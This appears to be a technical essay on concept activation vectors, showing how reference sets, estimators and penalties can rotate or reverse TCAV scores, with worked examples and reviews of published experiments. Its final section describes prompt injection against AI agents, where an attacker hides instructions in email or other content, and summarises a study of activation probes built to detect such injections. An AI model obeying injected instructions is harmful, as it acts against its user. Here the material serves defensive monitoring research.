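The predictions for ridge regression rest on a different theory from those for the difference of means. They come from equations in a 2021 doctoral thesis by Malik Tiomoko, one of the paper's authors. These equations formally require more examples than units, with both numbers growing in proportion, while the formulas for the mean and covariance of the difference of means don't. A typical probe dataset has far too few examples to meet this requirement, but Schnoor and colleagues note that such predictions are often accurate for finite samples.

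### Logistic regression with a growing reference set

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how quickly a logistic-regression CAV stabilizes as the reference set grows and the concept examples stay fixed. Schnoor and colleagues instead treated both sets as random. Fixing the concept examples suits a user who has 50 striped images and cannot get more.

The mathematics goes back to Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, which deals with problems such as fraud detection, where one class is very rare. As the common class grows, the offset b falls without limit, because the model must assign an ever lower probability to the rare class. Owen proved that the weight vector can still converge to a finite limit w_∞, which satisfies

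E_R[a e^(w_∞ · a)] / E_R[e^(w_∞ · a)] = ā_C

The left side is the mean of the reference distribution after each activation a has received the weight e^(w_∞ · a). The limit is thus the vector whose weights move the reference mean exactly onto the concept mean. For a Gaussian reference distribution it is

w_∞ = Σ_R⁻¹ (ā_C − μ_R)

The concept examples affect this limit only through their average. Owen tested this on 29,812 chemical compounds, 608 of them active against a disease target or in a similar test, by replacing all the active compounds with a single point at their average. The coefficients other than the offset changed by much less than their standard errors.

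Two small cases in the same paper show how convergence can fail. In the first, the common class followed a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, and the coefficient shrank towards zero as the class grew. In the second, the common class was spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the two rare examples, at 0.5 and 2, averaged 1.25. No weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 can equal 1.25, and the coefficient rose from 2.85 with 10 common examples to 9.54 with 100,000, with no sign of a limit.

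Wenkmann and Garreau add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the regression, as the usual TCAV software does, and make four assumptions:

- The reference activations surround the concept mean. In every direction from ā_C, at least some fixed share of them lies beyond some fixed distance.
- The offset falls at the rate that balances the growth of the reference set, so that n_R e^b approaches a constant.
- The CAV converges to some fixed vector w_∞.
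- The reference activations have light tails. This is true of Gaussian activations and of any activations that stay within fixed bounds.

They then prove that the error is asymptotically normal:

√n_R (w − w_∞) → N(0, Σ)

Under a further technical condition, the covariance of the CAV is approximately Σ/n_R, so using ten times as many reference examples reduces the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. An image's sensitivity score is a linear function of the CAV, so its variance falls at the same rate. TCAV scores depend on the signs of the sensitivity scores, so their variance may not fall in this way.

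The theorem assumes that the CAV converges and gives the rate. Wenkmann and Garreau support the assumptions with numerical checks. For the surrounding condition, they plot activations from a small network in two dimensions, with points on all sides of the mean. This is weak evidence that the condition holds in a layer with 100,000 units. Owen points out that a distribution confined to a flat subspace surrounds no point. Activations would be confined in this way in any layer where one unit is always zero for reference images. The penalty still ensures that each finite sample has a unique solution.

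An identity in their proof gives the limit a familiar form:

w_∞ = (n_C/λ)(ā_C − μ̃_R)

where μ̃_R is the reference mean under the weights e^(w_∞ · a). For a Gaussian reference distribution, this becomes

w_∞ = (Σ_R + (λ/n_C) I)⁻¹ (ā_C − μ_R)

As with ridge regression, a strong penalty leads to the direction of the difference of means. A weak one leads to Owen's limit.

### How large the constant can be

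A rate of 1/n_R does not tell a user how many examples are enough, since Σ may be very large. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out the variance without a penalty. For a single unit with a Gaussian reference distribution, it is approximately

Var(w) ≈ e^(d²)(d² + 1)/(s² n_R)

where s is the standard deviation of the reference activations and d is the distance between the concept mean and the reference mean, measured in units of s. For s = 1, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 540 reference examples at d = 1, 27,000 at d = 2 and 8 million at d = 3. Goldman and Zhang themselves give a rougher and even higher figure, about 100 million, for distances above three.

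This growth occurs because, when the concept mean lies far in the tail of the reference distribution, the few reference examples near it receive almost all the weight, and a new draw may contain quite different ones. The unpenalised vector is therefore less stable when the groups are well separated. A penalty limits this effect, and the difference of means avoids it, because for fixed concept examples its total variance is exactly tr(Σ_R)/n_R, whatever the distance between the means.

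Wenkmann and Garreau also give results for support vector machines. Their theorem for the ordinary hinge loss, the SVM's training loss, is hard to apply. It averages the loss over all examples, so a fixed number of concept examples has no influence in the limit, and a vector of length zero with an offset of −1 minimises what remains. Their result for SVMs that give both groups equal total weight is more useful. If no activation is longer than K, the total variance is at most

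2K²/(λ² n_R)

where λ is again the strength of the penalty. This bound holds for every size of reference set, although it can be far above the actual variance if the penalty is weak. It applies to a classifier without an offset and extends to concept activation regions, a variant of CAVs with curved boundaries.

### Measurements on four kinds of data

To test the 1/n_R rate, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of reference examples from 10 to 300. At each size they computed 50 CAVs, each with a new random sample, and added up the variances of all the coordinates. The pools they sampled from ranged from 1,000 images to 50,000 texts. They repeated the procedure ten times.

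| Data | Models | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and a vision transformer | striped, zigzagged, dotted |
| Census records | small network predicting whether income exceeds $50,000 | male, female |
| Film reviews | a BERT sentiment classifier and the language model SmolLM2-1.7B | positive, negative and neutral adjectives |
| Images with text | CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 | striped, zigzagged, dotted |

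They report that the variance fell roughly as 1/n_R for all types of data, models and estimators. They fitted curves of the form a/n_R + b, which differ widely between estimators. The constant b is the part of the variance that more reference examples do not remove within the tested range. The following values come from their fits for an early layer of ResNet-50.

| Estimator | Fitted variance | At 10 examples | At 300 examples | Reduction |
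|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/n_R + 0.0106 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/n_R + 0.0999 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| SVM (hinge loss) | 3.01/n_R + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

An exact 1/n_R law would give a 30-fold reduction. The difference of means comes close, and in a later layer its constant was nearly zero. For the SVM, the constant dominates from about six reference examples onwards, so "roughly 1/n_R" overstates how closely it follows the law. Similar constants appeared for SVMs on the census data and, to a lesser extent, on the film reviews. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute slower convergence in some settings to their theorems being asymptotic, and 300 examples may be too few to reach the regime the theorems describe.

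On the census data, they also varied the training setup. Different random starting points for logistic regression gave almost identical curves, so the variation probably came mainly from the sampled reference examples. A stronger penalty lowered the variance. Changing the layer, the scaling of the activations or the optimiser affected the size of the variance but not its downward trend.

In a separate experiment, they kept the reference procedure the same and varied the number of concept examples. More concept examples also made the CAVs more stable in all four kinds of data, as expected from the term Σ_C/n_C. For applications that need a stable vector, such as removing a bias from a network, they recommend the difference of means with as many reference examples as the available compute allows.

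### What remains after the noise has gone

Suppose that w* is the vector the user is really after, for example the average change in activation when stripes are added to otherwise identical pictures. The expected squared error of a difference-of-means CAV splits into two parts:

E‖w − w*‖² = ‖(μ_C − μ_R) − w*‖² + [tr(Σ_C)/n_C + tr(Σ_R)/n_R]

More examples shrink the terms in square brackets, which are the sampling noise. Drawing more examples from the same distribution does not change the other part, which depends on whether μ_R is a suitable starting point for measuring stripes. For logistic regression, the vector likewise converges to a limit that depends on the reference distribution.

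In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues computed difference-of-means CAVs for ten bird attributes from 40, 160 or 400 photographs, with 250 redraws per setting. The variance fell approximately as 1/N, where N is the total number of examples. They also calculated two more precise directions for each attribute. One contrasted all the birds that had the attribute with all those that lacked it, so it could partly reflect which species were common in each group. The other made the contrast within each species and then averaged the results. They also tested smoothed versions of the TCAV score, in which a sensitivity near zero counts in part instead of fully or not at all. The error of some of these versions, measured against the second direction, rose slightly as N grew. They attribute this to the fixed gap between the two directions, which became more visible as the noise shrank.

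In the toy example, the two sources of reference images give mean CAVs of (4, 3) and (−3, 4). With 50 examples of each kind and the variances assumed above, the CAVs from each source typically lie within about 5 degrees of their mean. With 5,000 of each kind, the scatter shrinks to about half a degree, but the two means are still at right angles.

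## How the reference distribution can decide the direction of the vector

In the toy example, the two sources of reference images give mean CAVs at right angles to each other. Schnoor and colleagues do not say when such a change of reference reverses the sign of a sensitivity score, but for the difference-of-means CAV, the condition follows from the vector's expected value.

### When a sensitivity score is positive

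For an image with class gradient z, the expected sensitivity score is

E[S(x)] = z · (μ_C − μ_R) = z · μ_C − z · μ_R

Each term on the right is a position along the class gradient. The score is positive if the concept examples lie further along the gradient on average than the reference examples, and negative if they lie less far. The sign therefore depends on the reference examples as well as the concept examples.

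For a given image, the reference means that produce a positive score fill the half of the latent space on one side of a flat boundary that passes through μ_C and is perpendicular to z. Real images cannot produce every possible mean activation, so the user's choice is narrower than this.

In the toy example, zebra image B has the gradient (1, −1). Along that direction, the striped images are at position 1, the first reference source is at 0 and the second is at 8, so B's sensitivity changes from positive to negative when the second source replaces the first.

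### One concept with two reference sets

A second example shows that a classifier's accuracy does not reveal such a reversal. The concept examples have mean activation μ_C = (3, 1), and the class gradient is z = (1, −1). In every group, the two units vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores in the table use unnormalized CAVs.

| Reference mean | CAV | Sensitivity score | Error rate of the best classifier |
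|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 1) | +2 | 0.08% |
| (3, −3) | (0, 4) | −4 | 0.003% |

The two CAVs have a cosine similarity of about 0.32, an angle of 72 degrees, yet each separates the two sets it was computed from almost perfectly. Sampling noise is far too small to explain the reversal, because with 50 examples of each kind, the standard deviation of either score is only 0.14. Using Fisher's discriminant would not remove the reversal either. The activations here vary equally in all directions, so the discriminant points the same way as the difference of means.

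High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a CAV points in the right direction. If the user adjusts the threshold, the first CAV even separates the concept examples from the second reference set with about 90 per cent accuracy.

Even when the two sets stay the same, they do not determine the vector's direction precisely. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) rotated a trained vector away from its best position and found that the classification loss stayed low over a considerable angle. In the second row of the table, a vector rotated by 60 degrees would still be 98 per cent accurate.

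Both scores can be correct for the same network. Suppose the first unit responds to any strong pattern, while the second is positive for stripes and negative for other patterns. Suppose also that the first reference set contains plain images and the second contains images with other patterns. The class output then rises when an image changes from plain to striped, but falls when it changes from another pattern to stripes.

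### The last layer before a linear output

In many classifiers, the class outputs are linear functions of the last hidden layer:

h_k(a) = v_k · a + b_k

The class gradient at this layer is v_k for every input. The offset b_k cancels in the subtraction, so the sensitivity score for a difference-of-means CAV is

S = (mean class-k output on the concept examples) − (mean class-k output on the reference examples)

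This holds exactly for any two sets of images. Photographs of zebras matter only if they are in one of the sets. The user could get the same number without a CAV by running both sets through the network and taking the difference between their average zebra outputs. The TCAV score is 1 if the striped pictures have the higher average and 0 if the reference pictures do.

A reference set that contains many members of the class can therefore reverse the result. Suppose the average zebra output is 4 for striped pictures, 15 for zebra photographs and −1 for all other photographs. If a share q of the reference set shows zebras, the set's average output is −1 + 16q, which exceeds the striped pictures' average of 4 once q is above about 31 per cent.

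Zebras are one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they make up about 0.1 per cent of a uniform sample and hardly affect its average output. If a network only distinguishes zebras from horses, half of a balanced training set shows zebras. Reference images drawn from that set would have an average output of 7, the sensitivity would be −3 and the TCAV score would be 0. The network might rely entirely on stripes and still produce this result, because striped fabric looks less like a zebra than the zebra images in the reference set do. Sampling from the training set, as Wenkmann and Garreau describe, is therefore much riskier for a two-class medical classifier than for an ImageNet network. Following Captum's advice to keep the class out of the reference set avoids the problem.

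In earlier layers, the gradient differs from image to image, and the score compares linear approximations of the class output instead of actual outputs. Zebras in the reference set still tend to lower the sensitivities there, but how much depends on the image.

### What the vector encodes besides the concept

To see what else enters the vector, let μ_0 be the mean activation that the concept pictures would have if someone removed only the concept from them. Then

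μ_C − μ_R = (μ_C − μ_0) + (μ_0 − μ_R)

The first bracket is the effect of the concept. The second contains every other difference between the concept and reference pictures, and it depends on the kind of reference set.

With random noise as the reference, the second bracket contains everything that distinguishes photographs from static, which can be much larger than the concept. Suppose the "photograph" part of a CAV for "blue" has length 10 and the colour part has length 2, at right angles to it. The CAV then points 79 degrees away from the colour direction. A CAV for another colour, with the same "photograph" part and the opposite colour part, would have a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the "blue" one. Both colours would get positive scores for any class whose output rises for photographs in general.

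Using random natural images as the non-concept examples removes from the vector what most photographs have in common. The vector still reflects whatever is peculiar to the concept pictures, such as close-up framing, as well as the peculiarities of the image collection. For example, about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a vector that starts from the average ImageNet photograph points slightly away from dogs.

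Some random photographs also contain the concept, which does less harm than one might expect. If a share c of the reference images has the same mean activation as the concept examples, and the rest have mean μ_N, then

μ_C − μ_R = (1 − c)(μ_C − μ_N)

The vector becomes shorter but keeps its direction.

Random images have a different effect on concepts that exclude each other. In the synthetic images of Nicolson and colleagues, each shape has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the vector for "red" also encodes "not blue" and "not green", and suggested that the network builds this exclusion into its activations. The subtraction could produce the same pattern by itself. If three colours are equally common in the reference set, the CAV for "red" is

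μ_red − (μ_red + μ_blue + μ_green)/3 = ⅔ μ_red − ⅓ μ_blue − ⅓ μ_green

Even if the network stored the three colours with equal strength in perpendicular directions, any two of these CAVs would have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

Matched counterexamples show the same scenes without the concept, so the second bracket is close to zero. The user still has to decide what replaces the concept. If plain surfaces replace the stripes, the vector encodes "patterned" as well as "striped". If dots replace them, the vector is the relative CAV from dots to stripes. A timestamp is easy to leave out of a picture, but a colour has to be replaced with another colour because every object has one.

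If two concepts share a reference set, both vectors start from the same point, the reference mean. When the two concept means and the reference mean are all equally far apart, the CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if the concepts are unrelated. Nicolson and colleagues suspected a shared reference set when skin-lesion concepts with opposite meanings had similar CAVs.

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes an approach that avoids random examples by averaging only the concept activations. This makes zero the implicit reference, but the location of zero is a matter of convention. An engineer could add a constant to every activation in a layer and correct for it in the next layer without changing any predictions. This would change the sensitivity score z · μ_C but not the difference μ_C − μ_R.

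### How the spread of the reference set tilts a classifier

Unlike the difference of means, classifiers also respond to the spread of the reference set.

Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional case with the concept direction (1, 1) and the class gradient (1, −1). These are perpendicular, so the class output does not respond to the concept. They then added noise along a line and rotated the line. The sensitivity stayed at zero for PatternCAV but changed with the angle of the noise for the SVM vector.

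Their noise affected both groups. Noise in the reference set alone is enough, as Owen's limit for unpenalised logistic regression with a large Gaussian reference set makes clear:

w_∞ = Σ_R⁻¹ (ā_C − μ_R)

The concept examples affect the vector only through their mean, while the reference examples also affect it through their covariance, and through their whole distribution if that is not Gaussian. The examples the user selects to define the concept therefore have less influence on the vector than the ones drawn at random.

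In the earlier example, with ā_C = (3, 1), μ_R = (0, 0) and z = (1, −1), changing the spread of the reference set can reverse the sign of the sensitivity. If both units have variance 0.25 in the reference set, w_∞ points in the direction (3, 1) and the sensitivity is positive. If the first unit's variance is 4 instead, w_∞ is (0.75, 4) and the sensitivity is −3.25, although the difference of means still gives +2 because the means are the same. The sign changes once the first unit's variance is more than three times the second's. This could easily happen if the user replaced uniform reference pictures with varied ones, since the first unit would then be a less reliable clue to the concept.

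A penalty counteracts the tilt. In Wenkmann and Garreau's version of the limit, the penalty adds λ/n_C to each variance, and the sensitivity in this example becomes positive again when λ/n_C exceeds about 1.6. A software package's default penalty can therefore determine whether a concept seems to count for or against a class.

The same tilt appears in newer work on language models. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies conceptors, which represent a concept by a matrix of weighted directions instead of a single vector. It shows that the gap between the means of two groups enters the matrix along the direction (R + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two means and R is the average covariance within the groups. Directions in which the activations vary widely within a group therefore count for less.

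Small subgroups of the reference set can also have a large influence on logistic regression. Owen gives an equation for reference distributions that consist of several Gaussian groups. Suppose that the main group has mean (0, 0), a smaller group of patterned but unstriped pictures has mean (3, −1), and every unit has variance 1 within each group. Solving the equation for the same concept mean and class gradient gives these values:

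| Share of patterned pictures | Their weight in the limit | Score, logistic regression | Score, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 1% | 39% | +0.45 | +1.96 |
| 10% | 56% | −0.23 | +1.6 |

Logistic regression gives the most weight to the reference examples that are hardest to tell from the concept. Sampling from a different photo collection may change how many of these examples the reference set contains, even if it hardly changes the average picture.

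Layers whose activations are never negative have another problem. Suppose one unit responds to dogs, so it is zero for all 50 striped pictures but positive for some random photographs. In Owen's limit, the weighted reference mean of this unit must also be zero. No finite weight can achieve that, so the unit's coefficient falls without bound as the reference set grows. Owen describes the equivalent problem for a yes-or-no variable that is never "yes" in the rare class. Without a penalty, the vector for "striped" could mainly encode the absence of dogs. In the difference of means, the unit's coefficient is only the negative of its average over the reference set.

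Because the concept examples affect the vector only through their mean, a mixed concept set can also produce a misleading vector. If half the striped pictures show fabric and half show animals, their average may resemble neither. When the rare examples form distinct clusters, Owen suggests fitting a separate regression to each.

Most CAV computations do not come close to meeting the conditions of the unpenalised limit. A layer usually has many more units than there are examples, so some flat boundary separates the two sets perfectly. Owen cites a 1981 result by Silvapulle that unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution in this case. The penalty or the stopping rule then determines which of the many separating directions the software returns. Owen's formulas therefore show how the reference distribution affects the vector, but they do not predict the CAV from 60 striped and 60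 random pictures.

### The vector as a contrast

One can reply that a CAV is a contrast by construction, so it should change when one side of the contrast changes. The idea goes back to the relative CAVs in the original TCAV paper, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) note there that vectors for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. They regard this as natural and use it to make finer comparisons between such concepts.

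Walker drops the non-concept class and computes only vectors from one named concept to another. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the vector from 7 to 0 represents how to turn a 7 into a 0, and there is no reason to expect it to match the vector from 6 to 0. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues make the same point about sentiment. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" contrasts praise with criticism, while comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" contrasts praise with the absence of judgement.

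On this view, the scores of +2 and −4 are both correct because they come from different comparisons, just as a drug can do better than a placebo and worse than an older drug.

The algebra of the difference of means supports this reading. For any other set of images D,

(μ_C − μ_D) + (μ_D − μ_R) = μ_C − μ_R

Replacing one reference set with another therefore changes the CAV by the difference between the two reference means. That difference is itself a CAV, which the user can compute and examine. Walker tested whether trained vectors add up this way by summing the vectors for two successive digit changes and comparing the result with the vector for the direct change. The direct vector was usually the candidate closest to the sum. This was less reliable for ordinary CAVs than for Walker's own vectors, which are based on pairs of examples on either side of the boundary between two concepts.

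Comparisons between concepts are more robust than single scores. If two concepts with means μ_1 and μ_2 share a reference set, the difference between their sensitivity scores is

z · (μ_1 − μ_R) − z · (μ_2 − μ_R) = z · (μ_1 − μ_2)

and the reference mean cancels. For example, if stripes are at position 2 along the class gradient and dots at position −1, stripes score 3 points higher than dots with any reference set. With the two reference sets from the earlier example, the scores are 2 and −1 in the first case and −4 and −7 in the second. The cancellation works only if the CAVs keep their original lengths, whereas Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity score with a CAV of length one. It also does not carry over to TCAV scores, which depend on the sign of each sensitivity.

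A concept vector's dependence on its reference set is a defect only when the contrast between the concept and reference images goes unstated. For example, "stripes matter for zebras" omits the contrast, which could be stated as "moving from the average ImageNet photograph towards striped pictures raises the zebra output." That description is sufficient when the vector is a difference of means, because only the reference mean matters. It is insufficient when the vector comes from a classifier, because the spread of the reference images and the strength of the regularization penalty can reverse the sign of the effect even if both means stay the same. Random photographs, the usual reference set, also make the contrast hard to interpret because their average does not correspond to any recognizable kind of picture.

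## Experiments that changed the reference set

The formulas show that a new reference distribution can reverse a sensitivity score, but not how often this happens in trained networks. To find out, an experimenter would keep the network, layer, concept examples and estimator fixed, replace only the reference set, and compare the two vectors and their TCAV scores. Few experiments come close to this design, and most also change the concept examples.

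### Two reference sets for a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues ran the best test on images. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, to tell melanomas from other lesions. It reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images, which means it gave a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen other lesion about 91% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

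Twelve clinical concepts came from derm7pt, a collection labelled by experts. Structures such as streaks or blood vessels are labelled regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical), or absent. Nicolson and colleagues labelled three more concepts by hand: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. These are features of the photograph, not the lesion, and a classifier might wrongly rely on them. Each concept had 70 example images and 30 CAVs, one for each random draw of the reference set.

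The experiments on medical concepts used two kinds of reference set. With random images, the linear classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, so some did no better than chance. With images labelled "absent" for the structure, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. For the three photographic features, accuracy was 80 to 90 per cent. Each classifier was tested on the same kind of reference image it was trained on, so the gain from "absent" images does not prove that the vectors improved. Any random images that also showed the structure would have been harder to tell from the concept examples.

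The similarities between vectors changed more strikingly. With "absent" images as the reference, the most similar CAVs were often those for concepts with opposite meanings. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random images. Nicolson and colleagues had expected opposites to be less similar to each other than to other concepts. They concluded that the vectors did not represent the concepts they were labeled with, and that the reference set can substantially change a CAV even though users define it by choosing concept examples.

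The TCAV scores, however, were similar with both reference sets. Many were consistent across layers, and the irregular and atypical structures scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the network reasons like an expert. Nicolson and colleagues declined to interpret either set of scores, because one set of vectors had poor accuracy and the other had implausible similarities.

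The network and the concept images stayed the same, so this experiment isolates the effect of the reference set. It is good evidence that the reference set affects how CAVs relate to one another, but it doesn't show a TCAV score changing sign.

One possible reason is that the malignant output was higher for irregular lesions than for either kind of reference image, since lesions with irregular structures are probably melanomas more often than random lesions or lesions without the structure. In that case, a difference-of-means CAV in the last layer before a linear output would have a positive sensitivity score with either reference set, and something similar may hold in earlier layers. The score can therefore stay the same even when a new reference set changes what the vector represents.

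### Entanglement

Nicolson and colleagues call the problem with the lesion vectors entanglement, meaning that a CAV carries a second concept besides the one in its label. They count the CAV w for one concept as entangled with another if images that show the second concept have larger values of w · a than images that do not.

They demonstrated this with Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. They trained a small network on each of three versions:

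- In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles could be red.
- In the third, all triangles were red and all red shapes were triangles.

The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

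Entanglement also affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red to recognise them.

Each version had its own network and its own concept examples, so this demonstration does not isolate the effect of the reference set. In the second version, only triangles could be red, so every shape in a "red" concept image was a triangle. A vector that points from random images to red triangles therefore encodes "triangle" as well as "red". Using blue and green triangles as the reference set would remove the shared shape from a difference-of-means CAV. This fix is unavailable in the third version, which has no blue or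 green triangles.

Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities between colour CAVs in a larger version of Elements, which has six colours instead of three. Subtracting the average image can by itself give the CAVs of k equally common colours cosine similarities of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. The finding fits the idea that part of the apparent "not blue" in the vector for "red" comes from the reference set, although the network was also different.

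### Why opposites can look alike

Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the opposed lesion concepts had similar CAVs because they shared a reference set. They did not test this separately, but a simple model shows how it could happen. Let μ_0 be the mean activation of lesions without vascular structures, and let p be the change in mean activation when these structures are present. Regular structures also add a change r, and irregular ones subtract it. Suppose that p and r are perpendicular, with lengths 1.5 and 1, and that a random set contains equal numbers of lesions with regular, irregular and absent structures. The mean activation of the random set is μ_0 + ⅔p.

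| Reference set | CAV for "regular" | CAV for "irregular" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures absent | p + r | p − r | 0.38 |
| Random lesions | ⅓p + r | ⅓p − r | −0.60 |

Changing the reference set rotates each CAV by about 30 degrees, which is enough to make two similar vectors point in largely opposite directions. With "absent" images as the reference, both CAVs include the full difference between having no vascular structures and having some, but most of that difference cancels out when the reference images are random.

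On this account, the vector is a reasonable measure of the contrast between no vascular structures and regular ones, but the label "regular" describes only half of that contrast. Nicolson and colleagues are still right that a reader would misinterpret the score. A high TCAV score for "irregular vascular structures" could mean that the network responds to irregularity, or only that it responds to visible vessels.

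Sampling noise could also contribute. If two difference-of-means CAVs use the same reference images, any error in the average of those images enters both:

E[w_1 · w_2] = (μ_1 − μ_R) · (μ_2 − μ_R) + tr(Σ_R)/n_R

The last term is always positive, so shared images make even unrelated concepts look somewhat alike. Using separate reference images for each concept would remove this term but not the effect of the shared mean. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) describes a comparable check on emotion directions in a speech model. The similarity between emotions fell by roughly a third when the two directions came from recordings of different speakers instead of the same ten speakers. That check separated all the recordings, not just a reference set, but the same split would be easy to apply to the lesion images.

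### Two photo collections

An earlier experiment found far larger differences between vectors, but it changed more than the reference set. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined a ResNet18 that classifies photographs into the 365 scene types of the Places365 dataset. They computed CAVs for the same concepts from two other datasets, ADE20k with 19,733 images and Pascal with 10,103. They fitted the vectors by logistic regression on the network's penultimate layer and tuned the regularization strength on separate images.

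They compared 32 concepts, such as "ceiling", "sofa" and "tree", that were common enough in the two collections. The classifiers predicted these concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity is 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in a table. Across the individual concepts, the median is 0.078 and the mean is 0.087, which probably explains the discrepancy.

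| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.267 |
| Person | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.253 |
| Tree | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.172 |
| Table | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.060 |
| Sofa | 0.96 | 0.91 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 0.93 | 0.83 | −0.024 |

The penultimate layer of a ResNet18 has 512 units, so the cosine similarity of two random directions in it has a standard deviation of about 0.044. The average similarity for the 32 concepts is therefore above chance, but the two "sofa" vectors are no more alike than random ones, even though each detects sofas very well in its own collection.

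Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in what the collections show. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. Pascal bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k bedroom images show the whole room. Such differences affect both the concept and the non-concept images in the probe dataset. For "sofa", dogs can appear in pictures with or without sofas.

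The low similarities therefore cannot be assigned to the reference set alone. For a difference-of-means CAV, the change between the collections would be

w_A − w_P = (μ_C,A − μ_C,P) − (μ_R,A − μ_R,P)

where A stands for ADE20k and P for Pascal. If all Pascal photographs differed from ADE20k photographs in the same way, for example in their framing, the two brackets would be equal and the CAV would not change. Replacing only the reference set would leave the whole framing difference in the vector. Swapping both halves can thus have a smaller effect than swapping one, or a larger one. Two mixed CAVs, each with concept examples from one collection and reference examples from the other, would separate the two contributions.

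The estimator is another possible cause, since a different spread of backgrounds can by itself change the direction of a logistic-regression vector. Sampling noise probably plays a smaller part, because Ramaswamy and colleagues trained on about 11,800 images from one collection and 6,100 from the other, compared with about 120 in a typical probe dataset. But the rarest concepts had only a hundred or so positive examples, and comparing two vectors from the same collection would have shown how much of the gap is noise.

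### New negatives for language-model probes

Researchers who study language models also choose reference sets, but under other names. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations, and its negative examples are the reference set. Many researchers also steer a model's output by adding difference-of-means vectors to its activations. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the positive and negative prompts used to compute these vectors often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the concept.

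Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, varied only the negative examples. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's request. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes to detect injections in six open models that acted as agents in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. The probes read the activation just before the agent's next reply.

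In the usual training data, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations. The two sets therefore also differ in position in the conversation and in text length. A classifier that used seven such statistics and no activations reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new tasks in familiar applications.

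Kale and Vishwanath then added two kinds of negative example. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" is formatted like an injection but contains a harmless notice. They kept the same positive examples, layer and classifier (a logistic regression with a penalty). The table gives the median share of harmless cases that the probes wrongly flagged in familiar applications.

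| Negatives added | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 96% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

In applications the probes had not seen in training, adding both kinds of negative example reduced the share of clean twins the probes flagged from 39 to 6 per cent. Clean moments from other positions helped much less than twins did, so the benefit came mainly from the matching rather than the extra data.

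At least one of the additions in this table must have changed the vector, not only the classifier's offset b. New negatives also lower b, which can reduce false alarms even if the vector stays the same. But with a fixed vector, a stricter threshold reduces the flags for both kinds of harmless case together. Adding twins left 22 per cent of twins and 89 per cent of look-alikes flagged, while adding look-alikes left 37 per cent of twins and 12 per cent of look-alikes flagged. No single direction could produce both results. The figures are medians over six models, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. In Nicolson and colleagues' terms, the original probe was entangled with formatting and with position in the conversation.

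For each model, Kale and Vishwanath added only 445 to 584 twins, many of them repeats of the same moment, to at least 12,000 existing negatives. This would move the negatives' mean less than 5 per cent of the way towards the twins' mean, so a difference-of-means vector would hardly have changed. Logistic regression gives more weight to the negatives that most resemble the positives, which is how a few per cent of the reference set can have such a large effect.

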